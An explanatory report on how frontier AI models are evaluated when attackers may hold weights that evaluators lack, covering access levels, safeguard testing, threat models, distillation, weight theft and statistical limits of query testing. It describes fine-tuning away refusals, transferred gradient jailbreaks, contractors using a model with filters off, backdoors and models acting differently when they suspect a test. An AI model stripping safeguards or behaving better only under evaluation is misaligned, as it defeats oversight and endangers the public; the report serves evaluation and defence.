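# Evaluating frontier AI models when attackers may hold the weights and evaluators do not

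## What attackers and evaluators can each see and change

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, mostly keep them closed. A customer sends a request through an app or a programming interface (API), the model runs on the company's computers, and the customer receives only the answer. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Because a capable model might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, developers test their models for such dangers, as do outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and METR, an independent research organisation.

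Evaluators use this kind of test to predict what an attacker could get out of the model. The prediction can be wrong when the attacker can see or change things that the evaluators could not.

### How a model picks its next word

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Suppose a toy model is given the prompt "The soup is" and can continue with "hot", "cold" or "blue". It first turns the prompt into intermediate values called activations, which in this example are just 2 and 1. The model also has two weights for each candidate word, which are numbers set during training. These are (1, 0.5) for "hot", (0.5, 0.5) for "cold" and (−0.5, 0) for "blue". Multiplying each activation by its matching weight and adding the results gives each word a raw score, or logit, of 2.5 for "hot", 1.5 for "cold" and −1 for "blue". Raising the constant *e* to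 each score and dividing by the total gives token probabilities of about 72%, 26% and 2%. The model then outputs the most likely word or picks one at random according to these probabilities. Frontier models do this kind of arithmetic through many layers, with hundreds of billions of weights or more.

Suppose a tester wants to know what would make the model say "cold". Someone who sees only the output sees "hot", rewords the prompt, sees "hot" again, and cannot tell whether the new wording came any closer. Someone who also sees token probabilities might see the probability of "cold" rise from 26% to 30% and know to keep going. The holder of the weights can compute a gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would change the output. Here the gradient of the logarithm of the probability of "cold" is about −0.34 for the first activation and +0.01 for the second, so lowering the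 first should make "cold" more likely, while changing the second should have little effect. Lowering the first activation from 2 to 1 raises the probability of "cold" to 35%.

One gradient calculation covers every number in the model. A tester without the weights has to approximate it by varying the input and observing the output over many queries. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes many query-based attack algorithms as indirect or inefficient versions of what gradients supply directly. The advantage of having gradients is somewhat smaller for text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. An attacker can use gradients to guide the search for a prompt, but still has to search.

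An attacker who holds the weights can also edit them. Raising the first weight for "cold" from 0.5 to 1 gives it the same score as "hot", so each has a probability of 49%, with no change to the prompt. Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, makes many such edits at once and uses gradients to select them. Holding the weights matters so much to safety because the same kind of edit can weaken refusals. If "hot" were the first word of a refusal and "cold" the first word of a compliant answer, this edit would make the model as likely to start complying as to start refusing.

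### Names and levels for access

Black-box, or query-only, access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds features such as token probabilities, the model's raw reasoning, permission to fine-tune, or a reduced-safeguard version that does not refuse, which laboratories often call "helpful-only". White-box access means being able to use the weights, activations and gradients, on one's own machine or the developer's. An evaluator can therefore have white-box access without being able to take the weights away, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. They also add a category for paperwork, called outside-the-box access. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses the same term for code, documentation, data and internal evaluation results.

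Papers define black-box and grey-box access differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a view of the model's reasoning as grey-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies raw reasoning, helpful-only versions and the power to switch off filters as black-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys another company's model and has the logs and prompts but no access to the model's internals. Readers of an evaluation described as "grey-box" should therefore look for a list of what the evaluators had.

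Charnock and colleagues propose a standard taxonomy of access that covers information and time as well as the model itself. They combine the three into levels, AL1 to AL3, and match each level to a standard of "appropriate" access in the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's signatories commit to giving outside evaluators such access.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time | Standard in the EU code |
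|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, along with helpful-only versions and snapshots from training; read its raw reasoning; switch filters on and off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); topics in the training data; how the filters work and perform; assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | All of AL1; fine-tune on their own data; change how the model samples words; see token probabilities and filter responses | All of AL1; tool and run-time settings; internal test methods in detail | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
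| AL3 | All of AL2; use activations, gradients and logits in full; fine-tune towards any objective; examine the filters directly | All of AL2; breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Information affects how evaluators interpret a result. An evaluator who has read the system prompt can tell whether a model failed to answer a dangerous question because it could not or because it was instructed not to. Time matters because evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that broke. None of the three fully makes up for another. For example, a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour activated by a trigger, can stay very hard to find through queries even for someone who has the whole training set.

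The levels are a proposal, and the match to the EU code is the authors' own reading of a document they call open to interpretation. AL1 also asks for more than its label, "black-box model access and minimal information", suggests, since details of how the filters work count as "substantial" disclosure elsewhere in the same taxonomy. Practice has fallen short of even this level. Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. (The four "AI Assurance Levels" of Brundage and colleagues are a different scale, which grades how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.)

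### The model and the safeguards around it

A closed model has usually been trained to refuse certain requests, and the developer adds filters that screen customers' inputs and the model's outputs, monitors that look for patterns of misuse, and controls on accounts. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses "safeguards" for all of these, including any technical intervention that stops users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Others use the word only for the protections outside the model. The distinction matters because anyone who holds the weights also has the refusal training, though they can try to train it away, while the filters and account controls stay on the developer's servers.

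From outside, a refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look the same. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated the two by running the whole system themselves, with one text filter in front of two open-weight models and 100 prompts in each condition. The filter produced none of the refusals when the harmful request arrived in a form it did not read, and 41–45% of them when it read disguised requests exactly as an attacker would send them. Its share was 99% when the experimenters gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which no real filter would receive. An ordinary results table would describe all three conditions in the same words. The researchers could tell the two kinds of refusal apart because they knew the exact text their filter returned, which a tester who can only query somebody else's product does not know. The experiment does not measure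 how much harm each part prevents, but it is a good reason to distrust a claim such as "the filter stopped 90% of attacks" from anyone who could not separate the filter's blocks from the model's refusals.

This division leads to two kinds of test. A capability test measures what the model can do, and a safeguard test measures how well the protections hold against someone trying to get past them. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses capability evaluations to assess whether protections are necessary and red teaming (deliberate attack by testers) to assess whether they are sufficient. Confusing the two makes both kinds of result unreliable. A model that refuses a question on virus design scores zero on it whether or not it knows the answer, so OpenAI, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), asks evaluators to report how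 many results refusals compromised. Removing the safeguards is a cleaner remedy. AISI disabled the cyber filters on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to measure its underlying skill, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026).

An evaluation score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capability, has no natural stopping point. In one AISI cyber evaluation that OpenAI cites, a tenfold larger computing budget improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes treating capability results as lower bounds for this reason, and recommends that developers publish scores from before and after they apply safeguards.

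### What an attack success rate counts

Safeguard tests usually end in an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out that most published rates count goals, such as individual harmful questions, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. In one comparison they re-examined, the method that scored 89% had 392 tries at each question, while its rival, which scored 31%, had one. If each try independently works with probability *p*, at least one of *K* tries works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries.

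A person, or more often another model, decides whether each answer counts as a success, and this judge adds its own errors to the measurement. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge marks as successes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In one worked example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems.

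Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate is meaningful only alongside a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, the attacker's goals, and the conditions the attacker works under. Those conditions include the attacker's access to the model. Their analysis covers prompting attacks and excludes attacks on the weights, which need a different setup.

### Three mismatches

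An attacker may get the weights through theft, a later public release or a close copy, while the evaluator can only query the model. The attacker can then run the model without filters and fine-tune away its refusals. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. The evaluator learns almost nothing about this attacker from a low attack success rate against the finished product. A capability test on a version with reduced safeguards is more useful because it gives a lower bound on the capabilities the attacker has acquired.

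When attackers and evaluators can both only query the model, the test resembles the threat much more closely. Evaluators may still try far fewer attacks, because they might have a week while attackers may have months. Attackers who can only query the target can also develop attacks on other models whose weights are open. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient-based attacks on open models and then transferred to these closed ones. An evaluator who sends only hand-written prompts would therefore underestimate even an attacker without access to the target's weights.

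The remaining mismatch is between developers and outside evaluators, with no attacker involved. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams may have full access to a model and its training, while external researchers can often only query it. Someone may already know about the dangerous behaviour, but an outsider may not be able to check what the developer says about it. Brundage and colleagues report that access to non-public material usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. In one evaluation, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is better than no attestation, but METR still has to rely on OpenAI's word.

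### Whether queries are enough

When Casper and colleagues made their case in 2024, publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had involved queries and limited documentation such as model cards. Some in the industry wanted to keep it that way. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google had argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing.

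The paper's central objection to testing by queries alone is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so their guesses about which ones matter shape the result, and they miss rare failures such as backdoors. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With white-box access, evaluators can use gradients to find failures that human testers would be unlikely to find, including ones triggered by prompts that look like gibberish. They can also use fine-tuning to bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed. Interpretability tools, which read a model's activations, can sometimes offer evidence that a problem is absent, whereas queries can only show that one is present. The paper gives the example of a model suspected of tailoring its answers to users' politics. If nothing in its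 activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence against the suspicion than any number of even-handed answers.

They hold that white-box audits are more useful even for a system that the public will only ever query. Their argument is persuasive about methods, but it has less support for frontier models. Much of the evidence came from image classifiers and open-weight language models, and they concede that some query-based attacks on language models are competitive and that methods for reading activations are imperfect. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, so the size of the gain there still had to be extrapolated. *AI Integrity* (2026) repeats that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that queries miss, but adds that the size of frontier models makes a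 comprehensive audit of either kind expensive.

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least query access. Models with the same training data, training procedure or architecture can behave quite differently, so inspecting any of these doesn't establish how the actual product behaves. Queries test the system that people will use. They also work on any architecture, so an auditor can run one standard test across companies and repeat it after every update, and they expose few trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare query access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every part.

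Cen and Alur go too far in saying that query results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, because a model may recognise a test and act differently. OpenAI reports that in Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5, 52% of the samples in one condition showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an evaluation, although it still answered correctly. Otherwise, Cen and Alur's paper conflicts less with the one by Casper and colleagues than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that query access is necessary but not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues never propose giving it up. Evaluators still need it because a white-box test of a bare model doesn't show whether the filters around the product work.

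Cen and Alur argue that how much access to demand beyond the minimum depends on who bears the burden of proof. They treat an audit as a statistical test with a starting presumption. If the auditor presumes that a system complies with the rules until proven otherwise, the developer has no incentive to disclose anything, because every gap in the evidence counts in its favour. The developer has a reason to give the auditor more access if the presumption is instead that the system does not comply.

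## Choosing the attacker the test must represent

Suppose outside testers spend a week trying to get a closed model to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), and they fail every time. Their failure is fairly good evidence that a customer with a week would also fail. It is weaker evidence about a criminal group with several accounts and three months, and almost no evidence about an intelligence service that has copied the weights. Evaluators therefore need to decide which attacker a test should represent before they design it.

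### Writing the threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues call for a threat model, which for a closed model should state the attacker's skill, money and time as well as their goals and access, and which safeguards are running. Evaluators should write this down before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to describe whichever attacker the system happened to stop.

A threat model for cyber misuse might read like this:

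> A criminal group with two competent programmers and no state backing wants a working exploit for a known flaw in widely used software. It has ten paid accounts, $20,000 and three months. It can query the finished product, with every filter and account control running, but it cannot fine-tune the model, see token probabilities or get the weights. It succeeds if the exploit runs on a test machine. Insiders and states are out of scope.

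These details determine what the testers do. With $20,000 the group could rent computers and practise on an open-weight model, so the testers should do that too. The group would probably also automate its work, so testers who only type questions into a chat window would be weaker than the group they represent. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes operators ranging from state services to lone individuals, and in most of the operations it covers, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. Anyone can download much of the software needed to do this.

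The number of accounts matters because developers ban accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, independently of the others, and the developer bans an account after 50 attempts. A group with ten accounts gets 500 attempts and a 39% chance that at least one works. If the group ran the model on its own computers, it could make 5,000 attempts and have a chance of over 99%. The success rate per attempt is 0.1% in both cases, so evaluators who report only that figure leave out the protection that bans provide.

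### Customers

An ordinary user faces every safeguard, including rate limits, which cap the number of requests. Monitors can detect a harmful series of requests even when each one looks harmless alone. The developer can also ban the account and fix weaknesses once it learns of them. A fair test uses the finished product under the same conditions. If the developer has exempted the testers' accounts from bans, the testers should report how many attempts they would have had without the exemption.

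Some customers can also fine-tune the model through the developer's service. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the filters, rate limits and bans still operate, and the developer can screen the training examples. But the customer may be able to weaken the refusal training with examples that get past the screening. Token probabilities help an attacker see whether a failed attempt came close, as when the probability of "cold" rose from 26% to 30% in the toy model, but they don't disable any safeguard.

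*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, counts both features as part of the public service that a developer must secure. Testers need the same features, with the same screening, to represent a customer who has them. If the developer doesn't offer the features to anyone, the threat model can leave this customer out.

### Copies trained on a model's answers

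An attacker can also use distillation, which means sending a closed model many prompts and training another model to give similar answers. The copy has different weights from the original and will probably lack some of its skills. But the attacker controls the copy completely, so they can compute gradients on it or change it at will.

While collecting the answers, the attacker is still a customer and has to avoid rate limits, monitoring and bans. RAND recommends limiting how many queries one set of credentials can make, though an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Most of the experts RAND consulted were very uncertain how feasible distillation and other AI-specific ways to obtain a model were. Once the copy exists, the target's filters and account controls don't affect it. The copy may also refuse few requests, since the attacker can delete refusals from the saved answers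 before training.

Outsiders can struggle to establish that one model is a copy of another. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on par with leading US models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities. Researchers at Graphistry suggested that it may be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has shown that this is true. Similar scores wouldn't prove distillation, because a company can reach them through its own training.

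The most direct test of this threat is to train a copy on as many of the target's answers as an attacker could realistically collect and measure what the copy can do. A cheaper option is to test a version of the target with reduced safeguards and treat its score as a cautious estimate of the copy's capability. That estimate could still be too low if the attacker started from a model that was already better than the target at the task.

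### Models anyone can download

Attackers may not need to copy a closed model if an open one is good enough. In August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

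GLM-5.3 was further behind at turning flaws into attacks. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In a six-hour run of ExploitGym, it completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Z.ai at first delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, and offered the most sensitive features only to vetted security partners. Such restrictions work only if Z.ai alone runs the model. At the end of September, Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, described GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model and reported on Anthropic's tests of it. Anthropic found the model's safeguards weak and said people could easily use it to generate harmful content. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. The August figures only partly support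 the "Mythos-class" label, since Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many exploit tasks.

Once an attacker has downloaded the weights, the model's capabilities matter more than the strength of its original safeguards. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated (NIST, 2026). But NIST tested only attacks made through prompts, and noted that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around even robust safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a developer who releases weights can never again control who uses the model or withdraw it.

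In July 2026, the US and UK AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 41 ExploitBench tasks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which is the most severe outcome. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. This difference is evidence against the view that restricting closed models no longer achieves much, which Uren (2026), among others, had taken a month earlier in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*.

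GLM-5.3's results a month later suggest that the gap may have narrowed, although its percentage score can't be compared directly with a count of severe outcomes. In mid-2026, safeguards on the best closed models still withheld a substantial ability to build exploits, but perhaps not much ability to find known flaws. Evaluators need to repeat the comparison whenever a stronger open model comes out.

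Evaluators can give the same tasks to the best open model, with its refusals removed, and to a version of the closed model with reduced safeguards. The difference between the scores roughly measures what the closed model's safeguards still protect. A small difference would make a successful jailbreak of the closed model less worrying, because the attacker could have got similar help from the open one.

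An attacker may also use the open model to develop attacks on the closed one. All the closed model's safeguards still operate in that case, so the testers should try attacks developed on open models against the finished product. How often such attacks transfer varies.

### Unauthorised use and stolen weights

People who work for a developer or its contractors can sometimes get more out of a model than customers can, without having its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this in April 2026 after a tip from outside the company. For about two weeks, the contractors could use Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, without the filters that block dangerous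 biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

*Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) also reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had accessed Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to a few major companies. This may be the same incident.

An API key lets someone query a model but not download it, so Anthropic could end the contractors' access by closing the route. But anyone testing Mythos Preview with every filter on would have underestimated what the contractors could get from it. To represent attackers like these, testers should query the least protected version the attackers could reach. Testers therefore need to find out which internal and contractor systems run without filters, and the developer may not have a complete list. Anthropic admitted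 that an earlier risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has since raised its published assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to low.

A developer cannot cut off someone who has stolen the weights. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights. Running a model is also far cheaper than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens to run a frontier model of that period. At that price, 5,000 attempts of 2,000 tokens each would cost less than $50.

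An attacker who steals the weights faces no filters or account controls, only the refusal training, which they can train away. The developer's later fixes don't reach the stolen copy. To represent this attacker, testers should at least measure the capabilities of a version of the model with reduced safeguards. Preferably, they should also fine-tune it for the dangerous task, because a thief could add skills as well as remove refusals. Tampering tests, which alter the weights to see what suppressed behaviour returns, can show how easily the refusals can be removed.

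Frontier models have leaked before. RAND's 2024 report cites leaks of a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and considers at least one of them to have been a leading model at the time. Neither company could undo the leak. Every additional organisation that holds the weights, including an outside evaluator, is another place they could leak from.

### How hard the weights are to steal

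Whether a threat model should include an attacker who steals the weights depends partly on how well the developer protects them. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers each should usually stop. RAND based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and breaking into buildings.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples | Some of the protections RAND adds at this level |
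|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; mass attacks with no particular target | Basic access controls; multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups with other priorities | Weights only on servers, never on local devices; logs of sensitive activity |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups; well-funded terrorists; disgruntled employees; industrial spies | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder; two independent layers of security |
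| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies; states that can run over 100 such operations a year | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states care about most | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

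Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. A developer can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more in another, because a thief needs only one way in. Limits on how fast data can leave rely on frontier models taking up terabytes. If the weights occupied 2 terabytes and the hardware let out 1 megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work.

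The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2 but much less about SL4 and SL5. A few believed that the SL3 protections would stop anyone, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible". The first revision of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* came out in May 2026.

RAND has also extended the scale to research know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that training techniques are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An attacker who stole only these techniques would not have the target model, but might be able to build a comparable one without safeguards.

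On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with security reviews of the companies put both at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, formerly of the White House National Security Council, has studied how both companies protect themselves and told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully" at level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, had also placed frontier companies at roughly this level.

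Anthropic disputed the account of the reviews, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because reviewers outside a company can't check many of its controls. But Anthropic had admitted a similar weakness in an August risk report, where it treated sophisticated insiders as outside the scope of its current safeguards, along with states using chains of previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard. One would expect a company at level 3 to exclude such states. Excluding sophisticated insiders may point to a slightly lower level, because RAND designed level 3 to stop insiders, though perhaps not the most sophisticated ones. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

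The gap may take a long time to close. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over suppliers and restrict employees' access. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models.

If these ratings are roughly right, evaluators of either company's models should treat a capable state as an attacker that could realistically obtain the weights, although a security level doesn't measure the probability of theft or how well the product resists misuse by customers. How much a state's access matters depends on the harm. A state with its own weapons scientists may gain less from a model's knowledge of biology than a small terrorist group would. But the state could use the model for hacking,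 and if it passed the weights on or lost control of them, the small group might get them too.

### Matching the test to the attacker

Many evaluations need to represent more than one attacker. A capability score from a model with reduced safeguards is relevant to everyone who might use the target model, because safeguards can only reduce what other attackers get out of that model. Safeguard results are harder to apply to other attackers, because different attackers face different safeguards.

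| Attacker | Access | Safeguards that still operate | Least test that represents the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Queries to the finished product | All of them: refusal training, filters, rate limits, monitoring and bans | Manual and automated attacks on the finished product, with realistic numbers of accounts, money and time |
| Customer with fine-tuning or token probabilities | Queries plus these features | Filters, rate limits, monitoring, bans and any screening of training examples; fine-tuning may weaken refusals | The same attacks, with the same features available to the testers |
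| Contractor or employee with unauthorised access | Queries, possibly with filters missing | Usually refusal training; the developer can end the access once it finds out | Queries to the least protected version that this person could reach |
| Someone who trains a copy | The target's answers, then full control of the copy | Account controls during collection; afterwards, only refusals that the copy has learned, which its owner can remove | Capability test of a copy trained on a realistic number of answers, or of a reduced-safeguard version of the target |
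| User of a comparable open-weight model | Full control of the open model; queries to the target | On the open model, only removable refusals; on the target, all of them | Capability test of the open model without refusals, plus attacks developed on it and tried against the target |
| Insider or thief with the weights | Full control of the target model | Only refusal training, which the holder can train away | Capability test of a reduced-safeguard version, preferably fine-tuned for the dangerous task |

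## What a query-only test can and cannot establish

Queries can show that a model gives harmful answers, but they can't prove that it never will. The value of a clean result depends mostly on how the evaluators chose their queries and whether the model's eventual users and attackers will choose theirs the same way.

### When random tests find nothing

Suppose evaluators send a model *n* requests, picked at random from the kind of traffic it will get, and every answer is harmless. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The evaluators look for the rate at which this chance is only 5%, because any higher rate would probably have produced a harmful answer. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the true rate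 is no higher than about 3/*n*.

After 3,000 harmless answers, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million requests. Lowering this upper limit to 0.01% takes ten times as many tests.

| Requests tested without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in 10 million requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
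| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure and that the tests are independent. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the limit after 3,000 tests rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. Evaluators who ask 300 questions ten times each also have 3,000 answers, but if the model's behaviour depends mainly on the question, they learn little more than they would from 300 tests, and the limit is closer to 1%.

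Asking each question only once can miss harmful answers, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful questions to five fairly small open-weight models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of the questions got a harmful one. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, 74% got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

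Judging errors could explain part of this rise. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one answer in a batch of 10,000, even if every answer is harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, itself a language model, is fallible. Even so, a single answer per question is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

### Attackers who search

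The 3/*n* limit applies to requests picked at random. It doesn't limit the success rate of an attacker who looks for requests that work.

A model might fail on only one request in a million, but fail every time it receives that request. A random test of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including it. The evaluators will almost certainly report that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and they will be right about ordinary traffic. But an attacker who finds the request can repeat it and succeed every time.

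Finding a better request may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to get past the safeguards. They estimated that Phi-4 would answer one question harmfully less than once in a million tries, but would answer its most successful rewording harmfully 19% of the time. An attacker who keeps the best rewordings and builds on them will get results further and further from the average that a random test measures.

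Evaluators can simulate this attacker only by running their own search. If the search fails, they learn that their method failed with the budget they had. They can't convert that result into a limit like 3/*n*, because their attempts are not a random sample of the attempts other people might make.

### When testing differs from real use

Ordinary users can also send requests that the tests hardly covered. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that developers test on data with very little snow and a customer then drives only in a snowy region. A model that recognised tests and behaved better during them would create the same problem.

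Srivastava calculates how wrong an evaluator's estimate of the risk can be in such cases, using four quantities:

- ε is the share of test inputs that trigger the bad behaviour.
- δ is the share of real-world inputs that trigger it.
- *L* is how much worse the model does on trigger inputs than on others, on a scale of harm from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of random test queries.

Imagine two models, one safe and one that behaves identically except on trigger inputs. Each random query misses the trigger with probability 1 − ε, so all *m* queries miss it with probability (1 − ε)^*m*. When that happens, the evaluator has seen the same answers that the other model would have given, and can only guess which model this is. If both models are equally likely, the guess is wrong half the time. The models' true risks differ by δ*L*, and a wrong guess puts the estimate at least half that distance from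 the truth. Multiplying the two halves by δ*L* and by the chance of missing every trigger gives an average error of at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

For example, suppose the trigger appears in 1 in 10,000 test inputs (ε = 0.0001) but in half of real-world inputs (δ = 0.5). The unsafe model always does harm on these inputs and never on others (*L* = 1), and the evaluator sends 1,000 random queries. The chance that none of them contains the trigger is about 90%, so the average error is at least 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. This is a large error, given that the true risk is 0 for one model and 0.5 for the other.

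The evaluator would need about 30,000 queries to have a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once. This number comes from rearranging the 3/*n* rule to get *n* = 3/ε.

Evaluators can also improve a test by choosing inputs closer to real use, instead of adding more queries. If the car's developers realised that some customers drive in snow, they could include snow in 1 in 10 of their tests instead of 1 in 10,000, and would need only about 30 random tests to encounter it. Srivastava's result applies when an evaluator draws from a fixed set of test inputs and has no information about real use. That is a good reason to find out what real inputs look like before running a larger test.

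### Evaluators who choose their queries

Most evaluators choose each query based on the model's earlier answers rather than at random. For them, Srivastava proves a much weaker limit, a worst-case error of at least (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε). With the numbers above, this is about 0.00002, some 5,000 times smaller than the limit for random queries.

The limit is this small because Srivastava's proof scatters the triggers at random, so any input the evaluator picks has the same small chance, ε, of being one. But an input from a real user then has the same chance on average, so the model does little harm overall.

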